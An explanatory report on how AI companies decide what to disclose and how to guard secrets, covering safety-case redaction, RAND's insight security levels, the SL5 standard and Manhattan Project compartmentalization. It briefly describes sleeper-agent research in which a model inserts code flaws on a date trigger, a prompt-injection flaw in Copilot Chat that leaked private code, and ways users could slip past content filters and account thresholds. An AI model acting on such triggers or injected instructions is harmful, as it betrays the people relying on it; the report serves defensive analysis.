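A threshold is a test result that commits the company to an action, such as delaying a release. Competitors could use the threshold to predict when the company will have to slow down, but criminals gain almost nothing from it. If the threshold is public, outsiders can notice when the company raises it.

Companies need to treat their settings for monitoring customers differently. For example, a company might have a person review an account after a certain number of suspicious requests. A user who knew the number could stay just below it, but only until the company changed it, which would take minutes.

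### The argument itself

The reasoning in a safety case mostly helps people who are not adversaries. Outside researchers can look for mistakes in it, and competitors can copy its good ideas, which may make their own models safer. But an attacker benefits if the reasoning shows that safety depends on a single safeguard. That information stays useful until the company adds another safeguard, which might not happen for years.

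An attacker who obtains a safety-case draft could start with the steps that staff question in margin comments. A lawyer suing the company could use the same comments to argue that it knew about a problem.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret safety work

Many security specialists distrust any safeguard that works only while its design is secret. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an encryption system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later phrased this as "the enemy knows the system". The security researcher Steven Bellovin recalls hearing from a former official at an NSA computer security center that staff there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

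The principle is practical because a key is short and its owner can replace it in seconds, while a design takes years to replace. A design also can't be kept secret indefinitely, because too many engineers know it and too many manuals and machines contain it. Publishing it lets other specialists attack it, and people come to trust a design that survives those attacks.

Anthropic followed this practice in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use, so publication gave criminals nothing to attack, and engineers learned about the problem with HAWK before they depended on it. The cryptographer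 Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at such attacks, because the world is still choosing its new standards.

Applied to AI, the objection is that a safeguard was never good if it fails once an adversary reads its safety case. Keeping the safety case secret then protects the company from embarrassment and hides the flaw from people who could have helped to fix it, while a capable spy may find the flaw anyway.

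Present AI safeguards do not meet Kerckhoffs's standard, which requires a system to stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public, and publishing their details will not make them meet it. A typical filter is a model trained on examples to recognize harmful requests. It has no key that the company can change after a leak. Its designers cannot list every request it will miss, and someone with a copy could try millions of requests in private until one got through. Cryptographers can estimate how much computing the best known attack on an algorithm needs, but nobody can give a comparable estimate for a filter.

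This reply justifies hiding the details of a filter, but not a whole safety case. A company that knows its safeguards depend on secrecy should use several, so that one leak doesn't defeat them all. It can also meet the principle in some of its work by keeping secret only the parts that, like keys, it can replace after a theft. Testers can publish how a test works but not the questions, and a company can explain how it monitors accounts but not the settings it uses.

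The December discovery showed that AI models could still find at least some weaknesses in the public algorithms that internet cryptography relies on, even after specialists had attacked them for years. Public scrutiny had made people too confident in these algorithms, but they would have had even less reason to trust one that nobody outside a single company had examined.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

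Kerckhoffs's principle applies to a system's design, so it does not settle whether to publish a newly found weakness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Attackers gain little from something they would soon have discovered themselves, or from something they cannot use. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The level of skill in that zone depends on the material published. An insight that only a handful of top scientists could have reached will help even very capable adversaries, while ready-made attack code can help people with almost no skill. In a safety document, the bare finding that a model has a dangerous ability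 is closer to the insight, and an unfixed weakness in a filter is closer to the code.

Disclosure helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, an effective defense exists, and they can distribute it easily. Flaws in ordinary software usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch in a few weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Secrecy may also fail, because attackers can often find such flaws on their own.

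In some other fields, disclosure helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher described how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key that opens one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Disclosing nuclear technology is worse still, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

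Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by arguing that another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense because every team could use it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which no software update can fix. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit they would not want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public control over AI companies. They present their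 framework as one input to publication decisions.

They wrote mainly about research papers, before companies had built today's safeguards, and safety documents fit neither side of their comparison neatly. A filter on a company's own servers is like ordinary software in that one repair protects everyone. But a repaired filter may still miss a slightly different request, whereas a good software patch removes the flaw permanently.

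### Delayed disclosure

People who find a flaw in software often tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Hacktron likewise told OpenAI about the route it had found into the company's code, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 for its language model GPT-2. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, so it held back the largest versions and released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays for software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several. The comparison is imperfect because a month is often long enough to fix a program, but no company could change the public's tendency to believe fake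 text, so OpenAI had no obvious date on which to end the delay.

Delay works best if defenders finish before someone else finds the flaw. That is hard with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, because so many organizations have to replace their cryptography. The two companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic, but old equipment without automatic updates will take much longer.

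The secret may not last that long. Schneier expects OpenAI's internal halt on cryptographic research to help for only "a few months", until openly available models catch up. That may be too pessimistic, because the companies made their discoveries with models stronger than any they had released. But both found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third team could too. Replacing the cryptography will not end all the harm, because the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and new standards cannot protect what they have already collected.

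Anthropic and OpenAI therefore published what defenders could use and withheld what attackers would need. An organization can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, but independent cryptographers cannot check the assurance that those standards are safe from the attack.

### A safety case, marked line by line

A company can divide a safety case in the same way. In the invented example below, a company wants to sell access to a model called Marten. "External reviewers only" marks a line that the company shows to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

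| Line in the safety case | Who may read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim.** Selling access to Marten will not give amateurs substantial help in breaking into factory control systems. | Public | Outsiders cannot hold the company to a claim they haven't seen. |
| **Scope.** This covers customers who use Marten on our servers. It does not cover theft of the weights. | Public | Readers might otherwise think the claim is broader. |
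| **Ability.** Without safeguards, Marten completed 14 of 40 simulated break-ins. Our last model completed 3. | Public | Factories need the warning, and rival models may soon do as well. |
| **Targets.** Marten did best against two makes of controller. | External reviewers only | The company is telling the two makers privately so that they can repair their products first. |
| **Effort.** Three specialists spent six weeks on the test and gave Marten up to 50 attempts at each task. | Public | Readers need this to judge the score. |
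| **Elicitation.** These instructions and tools worked best. | External reviewers only | Misusers and competitors could copy them, but reviewers need them to repeat the test. |
| **Tasks.** The 40 simulated break-ins are attached. | External reviewers only | A developer could train a model to pass or fail them. |
| **Safeguards.** A filter checks requests and answers. Staff close accounts that it blocks repeatedly. | Public | Attackers would discover both by using the service. |
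| **Filter result.** The filter missed 30 of 2,000 harmful requests written by testers. | Public | The figure shows that the filter is imperfect without showing how to get past it. |
| **Account setting.** We close an account after 10 blocked requests. | External reviewers only | A user who knew the number could stop at nine. |
| **Open weakness.** Most of the 30 missed requests have one feature in common. We will repair this by March 12. | Internal | Anyone with an account could exploit it today. Reviewers learn only how serious it is and when the repair is due. |
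| **Threshold.** We will suspend sales if the filter misses more than 3 percent in any monthly test. | Public | Outsiders can see whether the company keeps its promise. |
| **Main assumption.** Real attackers will send requests like the ones our testers wrote. | Public | Outside researchers may have evidence against it, and attackers already know what they plan to ask. |
| **Staff comment.** Priya thinks six weeks of testing was too short. | Internal | Her name helps nobody judge the case. Reviewers see the objection without it. |

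Reviewers cannot check the claim without knowing the account setting. The filter misses 1.5 percent of harmful requests. If each miss is independent of the others, a user who sends 50 different requests has a 53 percent chance (1 − 0.985^50) of getting at least one past the filter. If the company closes the account after 10 blocked requests, the chance falls to 14 percent (1 − 0.985^10). The misses are not independent, however, because most of them share a feature. A user who knew the feature could succeed much more often, so the company withholds that line until it has repaired the filter.

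Some of the marks should expire. The company can publish the line about controllers once the makers have repaired them, and the tasks once it has replaced them. If it misses the March 12 deadline, reviewers should hear about it. Otherwise, the company could use "internal until repaired" to hide a weakness permanently.

Before publication, someone who did not write the safety case should read all its public lines together, as Valsorda read the NSA's list, along with whatever else the company is about to publish. Suppose the company writes in its March 12 update notes that it changed how the filter handles one type of file, and on a help page that business customers will receive the update in April. Anyone who reads both learns what the weakness was and which customers' accounts still have it.

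## How can a company protect information spread across people, chats and documents?

After a company decides which lines of a safety case to withhold, it still has to keep them out of chat channels, personal laptops and dinner conversations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND, July 20, 2026) is the most detailed public guide to doing this. It covers only algorithmic insights, but many of its measures would also protect plans and test results, because these pass through the same channels and laptops.

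The guide pairs five grades of attacker with five levels of protection. A company chooses an insight to protect and the strongest attacker it wants to stop, then looks up roughly what protection it would need.

### How RAND built the framework

In May 2025 RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco. Ten specialists attended and another ten contributed separately. On worksheets, they answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could prevent it. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defenses. If an attack scored high for a criminal gang and the proposed defenses scored low, the draft level was too weak. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked for comments on a draft.

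Eight of the 20 panelists were security engineers or security managers, three specialized in human intelligence and three in hardware. Only one was an AI researcher, so the panel knew much more about security than about how research teams work. Readers can't check the scores, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full results covers a different subject and doesn't include them.

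RAND took its five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC), from its earlier work on model weights. Each grade's budget is for a single operation.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
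| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate or industrial spies; also any insider |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A leading state's top priority |

A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An AI company that interests such a state should therefore expect OC4 operations, even if it doubts it is anyone's top priority. RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same grade because defending against either takes about the same investment. Insiders have much less money and skill, but they start with access.

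### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | Using a software flaw that the company hasn't repaired |
| Misusing logins | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access system | 2 | Finding a mistake in its encryption |
| Going around the access system | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy on a laptop |
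| Attacks through AI systems | 5 | Getting restricted code out of a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Training an agent to apply for a job |
| Surveillance and network access | 9 | Hiding a recorder in a meeting room |
| Physical access | 9 | Taking a laptop from a hotel room |
| Suppliers | 4 | Corrupting free software that the company uses |

A real operation usually combines several of these. For example, Hacktron, the firm that tested OpenAI's security, used a flaw in outside software to get into an employee's account, and from there reached private code.

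Thirty-eight of the routes come from RAND's work on model weights. The other six are new, and five of them work because an insight can be small enough to see, hear or remember. Someone looking over an engineer's shoulder may be able to read one important setting, but couldn't copy terabytes of weights that way. In a 2016 experiment that RAND cites, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and, in 91 percent of attempts, got sensitive information just by looking.

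Spies can also watch or listen from outside a building, for example with a directional microphone that works at up to 150 meters, or plant a device inside. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers hid microphones in East Timor's cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil. This let Australia hear East Timor's plans, including what terms it would accept.

Two more of the new routes use people's memories. Former employees take knowledge with them, and a skilled questioner can draw it out of current employees. The sixth route is more speculative. An adversary could corrupt a model's training data so that, when a certain phrase or date appears, the model copies secrets to a place the adversary can reach. Anthropic researchers have shown that a model can write safe code when told the year is 2023 and insert flaws when told it is 2024, and that standard safety training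 didn't remove this behavior. They didn't show that anyone has used such a trigger to steal secrets.

### Why the experts worried most about people

Drawing information out of someone in conversation is called elicitation. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might remark that training runs above a certain size always fail. A researcher might reply that hers stopped failing once her team lowered one setting, without realizing that the stranger was after this secret.

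To get the same fact, a hacker would have to break into the company's network, find the right file and get it out, and could set off an alarm at each step. The dinner conversation costs very little and leaves nothing in any log. The experts rated approaches through people as highly feasible for every level of attacker. They thought even amateurs could succeed by exploiting former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

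The ranking may partly reflect who was on the panel. Most of the experts from intelligence agencies considered soundproofing and shielding essential, while some from cybersecurity considered them a poor use of money. Publicly known cases involve hackers about as often as spies with personal access, but they don't settle the matter because a secret revealed in conversation over dinner would never become a known case.

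### What each level adds

RAND's insight security levels (ISL) run from 1 to 5, and each is designed to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, plus RAND's measures for protecting model weights at that level.

At ISL1, the company follows ordinary good practice. It keeps experimental models off the public internet, turns off macros (small programs inside office documents that can carry malware) and installs software that detects attacks on laptops and servers. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly mention insights, but they can still read almost anything once logged in.

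At ISL2, managers start sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The company encrypts disks, manages the phones that staff use for work, and bans sending insights by text message or personal email. It also trains staff in operational security, collects equipment from people who leave, and gives employees a protected way to report security concerns.

ISL3 formalizes the managers' habit as compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only the parts it needs. Each compartment has a code word that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the list and records what passes between compartments. The company bans personal devices and USB drives for research, checks desks at random, and uses software that detects unusual behavior, such as someone opening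 hundreds of files they have never needed before. RAND says security-conscious defense contractors already work roughly like this.

ISL4 assumes that a foreign intelligence agency may already have an agent on the staff. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive files need two people to open them. If an employee copies part of a restricted file into a new document, the computer restricts the new document too. The company invisibly marks each person's copy and plants slightly altered versions so that it can trace a leaked copy to the leaker. Secure areas have soundproof rooms and ban Wi-Fi and personal phones, and guards may search bags at the exit. Staff need approval to travel abroad and must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They must also take vacations, because a stand-in may notice misuse that the absent employee has been hiding.

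ISL5 moves the most valuable insights into isolated buildings that meet the US government's standard for rooms holding its most sensitive intelligence. Staff need a government clearance or an equivalent, belong to only one compartment, can't work from home and may have to live on site. Different compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier doesn't expose them all. RAND says the lower levels can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that one could "plausibly" claim this for ISL5.

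A company can adopt most of ISL1 and ISL2 quickly. Shielding buildings and getting staff security clearances takes years, so a company that may need them by 2029 has to start planning now. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but argued over whether the highest ones are worth the lost productivity.

### One researcher's question at each level

RAND follows its example of the secret training recipe through all five levels. Dr. Chen, the researcher who asks about the recipe, works on training data and needs only a summary of how the savings depend on that data.

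| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files | The recipe, and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | An authorized researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but asking other compartments for more may raise an alert |
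| ISL4 | Two authorized people approve a marked summary, and the system re-encrypts it for her team | The same, but a leaked summary leads back to her copy |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes on her question, and staff carry the summary between buildings on a storage device | The same, with no network connection to the recipe |

The biggest change for this intruder comes at ISL2, when Dr. Chen stops receiving the recipe. RAND writes that at the top two levels an intruder in her systems would learn nothing about the other compartment. But the intruder would still find the summary there. Higher levels mainly make it harder to get from the summary to the recipe.

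Limiting access to the recipe greatly reduces the chance that an intruder steals it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and an intruder has a 0.1 percent chance of taking over any given account in a year. If every account can open the recipe, the chance of theft that year is 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). If only 20 accounts can open it, the chance is 2 percent (1 − 0.999^20).

That assumes the intruder takes accounts at random. A patient spy would find out who the 20 people are and approach them, so their names are worth hiding too. At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. But if the spy recruits one of the 20, that person already knows the recipe, so the compartment boundary protects only what the other teams know.

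The arrangement also depends on the summary's writer correctly judging which facts would let a skilled reader work out the rest. The writer may not know what other teams have already heard, so ten summaries that are each harmless alone could together reveal most of the recipe.

### How an AI assistant can cross a boundary

An internal AI assistant can accidentally undo these protections. A coding assistant is more useful if it can read all the company's code, so the company may give it wider access than any of its users has.

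Suppose Dr. Chen asks the assistant why her test run keeps failing. The assistant searches the company's code, finds the answer in the recipe team's files, which she isn't allowed to read, and quotes it to her. The company can prevent this by making the assistant search with Dr. Chen's permissions instead of its own.

That doesn't work if the company has trained the assistant on all its code. Part of the recipe is then in the assistant's weights, where file permissions can't block access to it. If Dr. Chen types the first line of a settings file, the assistant fills in the recipe's values. To prevent this, the company has to leave the recipe out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment. RAND's ISL2 calls for a review before anyone trains a model on highly sensitive insights, and requires the company to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary.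 ISL4 bans coding assistants that send data to an outside supplier.

Monitoring might not catch either leak. The assistant reads the recipe team's files all day, so one more reading looks normal.

Attackers can also deliberately make an assistant leak information. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let outsiders take code and passwords from private projects by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the assistant will read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this flaw as a real example.

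Permissions can't stop someone from piecing together a strategic plan from unrestricted information. In the invented case of the Norwegian data center, any employee could see the job advertisement, the travel photograph and the meeting called "Site N power". An assistant that searches all three could answer the question "Where are we building next?" without opening a restricted file.

An AI assistant that can search company files could spare a spy a lot of conspicuous searching. Rippling says its alleged spy made thousands of searches, but someone with an assistant might need only a few questions. Companies could record those questions and look for unusual ones. They could also restrict each answer as tightly as the most sensitive file it draws on, though this wouldn't help when an answer combines files that are each harmless on their own.

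### What the RAND framework leaves out

The framework covers the theft of methods. It doesn't cover business plans or safety documents, and it addresses sabotage only briefly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which insights deserve protection. They also don't rank the measures within a level, so a company that can implement only five of the ISL3 measures has to choose which ones itself.

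RAND warns that its list of attacks is incomplete and that companies shouldn't use the levels as a compliance checklist. The levels rest mainly on expert judgment, supported by some published research and past cases. RAND has no figures showing that companies at ISL3 lose fewer secrets than companies at ISL2.

### Would these measures have stopped the recorder at OpenAI?

The framework can still help with plans if a company works through a theft step by step. The recorder OpenAI found in its executive conference room is a good test. Leavy (2026) reports in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* that it was a $14 development board, a small circuit board engineers use to build gadgets. The table follows the prosecutors' allegations, which the accused engineer denies.

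| Step | RAND measure | Level | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a workplace tool about rooms and calendars | Software that flags unusual behavior | ISL3 | Perhaps, if it covers that tool |
| Entering the conference room | Fingerprint or similar check at the door | ISL4 | Yes, if the system refuses people who have no business there |
| Bringing in the recorder | Ban on outside devices, with searches | ISL4 | Probably, though a small board is easy to hide |
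| Recording the meetings | Soundproof walls and radio shielding | ISL4 | No, because the microphone is already inside |
| Collecting the recorder | Search on leaving | ISL4 | Perhaps |
| Uploading files to Dropbox | Software that blocks transfers of sensitive data | ISL3 | Yes, if it recognizes the files |
| Photographing files | Ban on personal phones | ISL4 | Yes, where the company enforces it |

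RAND also suggests monitoring for unexpected radio signals and scanning the network for unknown devices. Both could find a recorder that transmits, but not one that only saves sound to its own memory.

The table shows a gap in the framework. RAND designed ISL3 to stop insiders, but most of the measures that would keep an insider's recorder out of a room belong to ISL4. The only physical security measure listed at ISL3 is blocking the view through windows. An employee with a badge can plant a $14 recorder, but RAND mostly treats this as a job for an intelligence agency. RAND's lists also leave out regular searches of ordinary meeting rooms, although a person can look behind a television without special equipment.

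To protect its plans, a company could take a few ISL4 measures early in the rooms where executives meet, such as a restricted door, a phone locker and a weekly search. These cost little compared with a shielded building.

Compartments are harder to apply to plans. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments aren't allowed to belong to any other, but a chief executive can't set a launch date without knowing about the research, the computing power and the money. The people who know most about a company's plans are therefore the hardest to restrict to one compartment. The company can still withhold details that people in a meeting don't need. The directors may have to approve a data center lease, but only the negotiators need to know the highest rent the company would pay. Marked copies also work for plans, since the marks on a leaked set of board slides could show whose copy it was.

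Executives may also escape checks that apply to everyone else. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that security teams cannot overrule executives, and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting to one. The round number looks more like an impression than a survey result.

### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the nonprofit SL5 Task Force released a preliminary standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states. The group wants leading AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level of security within six months of deciding to. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on what companies must prepare years ahead, such as buildings, secure chips and vetted staff. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head among the contributors, but they don't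 necessarily endorse all of it.

The SL5 standard takes its name and idea from RAND's earlier report on weights, and it still focuses on weights. It puts a company's AI development on a network with no outside connections. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which run only approved software and physically limit how fast data can leave.

Thiergart and colleagues also list other things to protect, including research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models. Researchers would do that work on the isolated network, so a hacker on the internet couldn't reach it directly. But the strictest controls apply to the enclaves, and they would do little to protect a small secret. With outgoing data limited to one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to leave, while a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take less than a tenth of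 a second.

The standard's rules for staff have a similar emphasis, sorting jobs into five sensitivity tiers by access to the protected models and to critical security systems. A researcher who invents training methods but never handles weights could be in a low tier, with lighter checks. A separate document sets out the tiers in detail. In a comment on the forum Hacker News, luiscosio, who helped with the document, wrote that it also labels training data, test sets and the tools around AI agents. If so, it would cover some evaluation material.

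The building rules would make bugging much harder. Secure areas have no windows or wireless devices, and their walls muffle sound. Only people in the highest tier may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times, so an engineer would find it hard to plant a recorder alone. However, companies choose which building rules to apply based partly on whether they want to protect methods from theft as well as weights. A room where executives discuss prices and launch dates may not need to be in a secure area, because the standard doesn't list strategic plans among the things it protects.

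Thiergart and colleagues want companies to vet staff using a form modeled on the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. They say companies may need government help with vetting, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect this need at the highest levels. The SL5 Task Force also planned to build a prototype datacenter with leading AI companies in 2026, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

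### What companies do now

AI companies have started to restrict access to parts of their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times account of these measures from November. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

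These barriers resemble RAND's compartments, but they control where people can go, not what they can open on a laptop. They also wouldn't stop a spy who works in the closed area. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter control over which information employees can reach.

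Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets employees strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. In a filing before its shares began trading in November, it said it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they join, which a check at hiring can't detect.

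The number of counterintelligence jobs at AI companies is growing quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu, citing the data company Revelio Labs, gives OpenAI's figures as 22 in 2026 and nine in 2025. It also quotes a former US Secret Service agent who says both companies still can't find enough people.

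In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now advertises for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The job involves software for detecting sensitive data leaving the company and sudden changes in people's behavior. Both kinds of monitoring are ISL3 measures, so OpenAI has probably adopted at least part of that level.

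One outside estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading AI companies at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels. If so, they can defend against criminals and many insiders, but not a determined state. The estimate is hard to check because companies don't publish the details of their defenses, and a company can meet one part of a level while missing another.

According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some former employees weren't surprised to hear about the recorder.

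Guards and turnstiles also don't protect information that a company keeps on someone else's computers. Huxiu reports that testers looking for flaws in an outside system used by Anthropic reached meeting notes and pay data within 12 hours. A spy with the same access could have learned the company's plans and which employees might be open to a better offer.

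## What does secrecy cost research and safety work inside the company?

Every limit on who can read a document also limits who can use it or notice a mistake in it. Evidence of these effects inside AI companies is scarce. The best-documented cases come from the Second World War, when the US government suddenly imposed secrecy on thousands of scientists and businesses.

### Compartments and open meetings in the Manhattan Project

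General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, gave people only the information they needed for their jobs. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy rules, civilian scientists had introduced this practice before the Army took over, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The secretary of the scientists' organization later thought they had probably taken it too far.

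Groves had reasons for secrecy besides stopping spies. He testified in 1954 that if he had told his leading scientists about the whole project, they would have drifted from one interesting problem to another and neglected their own work. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, said such secrecy was essential to keep others from interfering with the project's command.

The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by keeping American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough of the explosive form of uranium. British scientists, who could compare notes, worked this out and told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944. Nobody can test that claim, and Szilard was a committed critic of the rules. But secrecy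 also helped the project. In 1940 American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, chose heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it.

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, Groves accepted a looser system. The physicist Edward Condon resigned in April 1943, telling the director, Robert Oppenheimer, that compartmentalization meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back", according to *Here's your damned organization chart*. That June, Oppenheimer wrote rules that the historian Alex Wellerstein calls an attempt at a middle ground between Groves and the scientists (*Documents from Restricted Data*).

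The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how secrecy worked inside Los Alamos. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Scientists from different groups also discussed their problems at a weekly meeting. Groves complained that they talked too much about the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the project's other sites, although Los Alamos needed both. Fences, mail censorship and travel limits separated the laboratory from the outside world.

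Ben Diven, who worked at Los Alamos, remembered the meetings as "one of the most important things" about the laboratory, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a more specific example in *Los Alamos From Below*. He recalled that the Army had sent young technicians to run calculations on IBM machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group and got permission to explain that they were calculating the energy of a bomb. The technicians then began improving the method and working at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

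That is nine times as fast, but other things had changed besides the explanation. Feynman had replaced a supervisor who neglected the group, and under him the group learned to run several problems through the machines at once. The technicians may have found this method because they understood the work, but a better manager might have achieved part of the gain without telling them any secrets.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

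Feynman's other story is about safety. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, but most of its staff didn't know what it was for. When they kept getting a measurement wrong, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos, against Army policy. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked if they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said they would, he asked if it wouldn't explode.

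The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium atoms. By Feynman's account, a dangerous reaction in water needs less than a hundredth as much uranium. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

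Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

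The plant's staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous buildup. When Feynman returned to check the blueprints, he pointed at a symbol he didn't recognize and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real flaw. Feynman had been lucky, but the engineers could recognize the problem because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

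Accounts differ on how close Oak Ridge came to an accident. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the staff had learned of the danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* also cites a 1988 communication from J. M. Googin, who said the staff already knew about the risk and had designed their equipment to avoid it. He said the visitor only persuaded them to add a larger safety margin, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. The accounts could both be partly true if the designers knew about the danger but the people moving containers did not. Even then, the Army was relying on designers to foresee every way that uninformed workers might use their equipment.

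### Spies who needed to know

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, separately supplied information that confirmed and added to what Fuchs gave. Fuchs lived in Feynman's dormitory and lent him a car. Feynman later learned that Fuchs also used the car to take secrets to Santa Fe.

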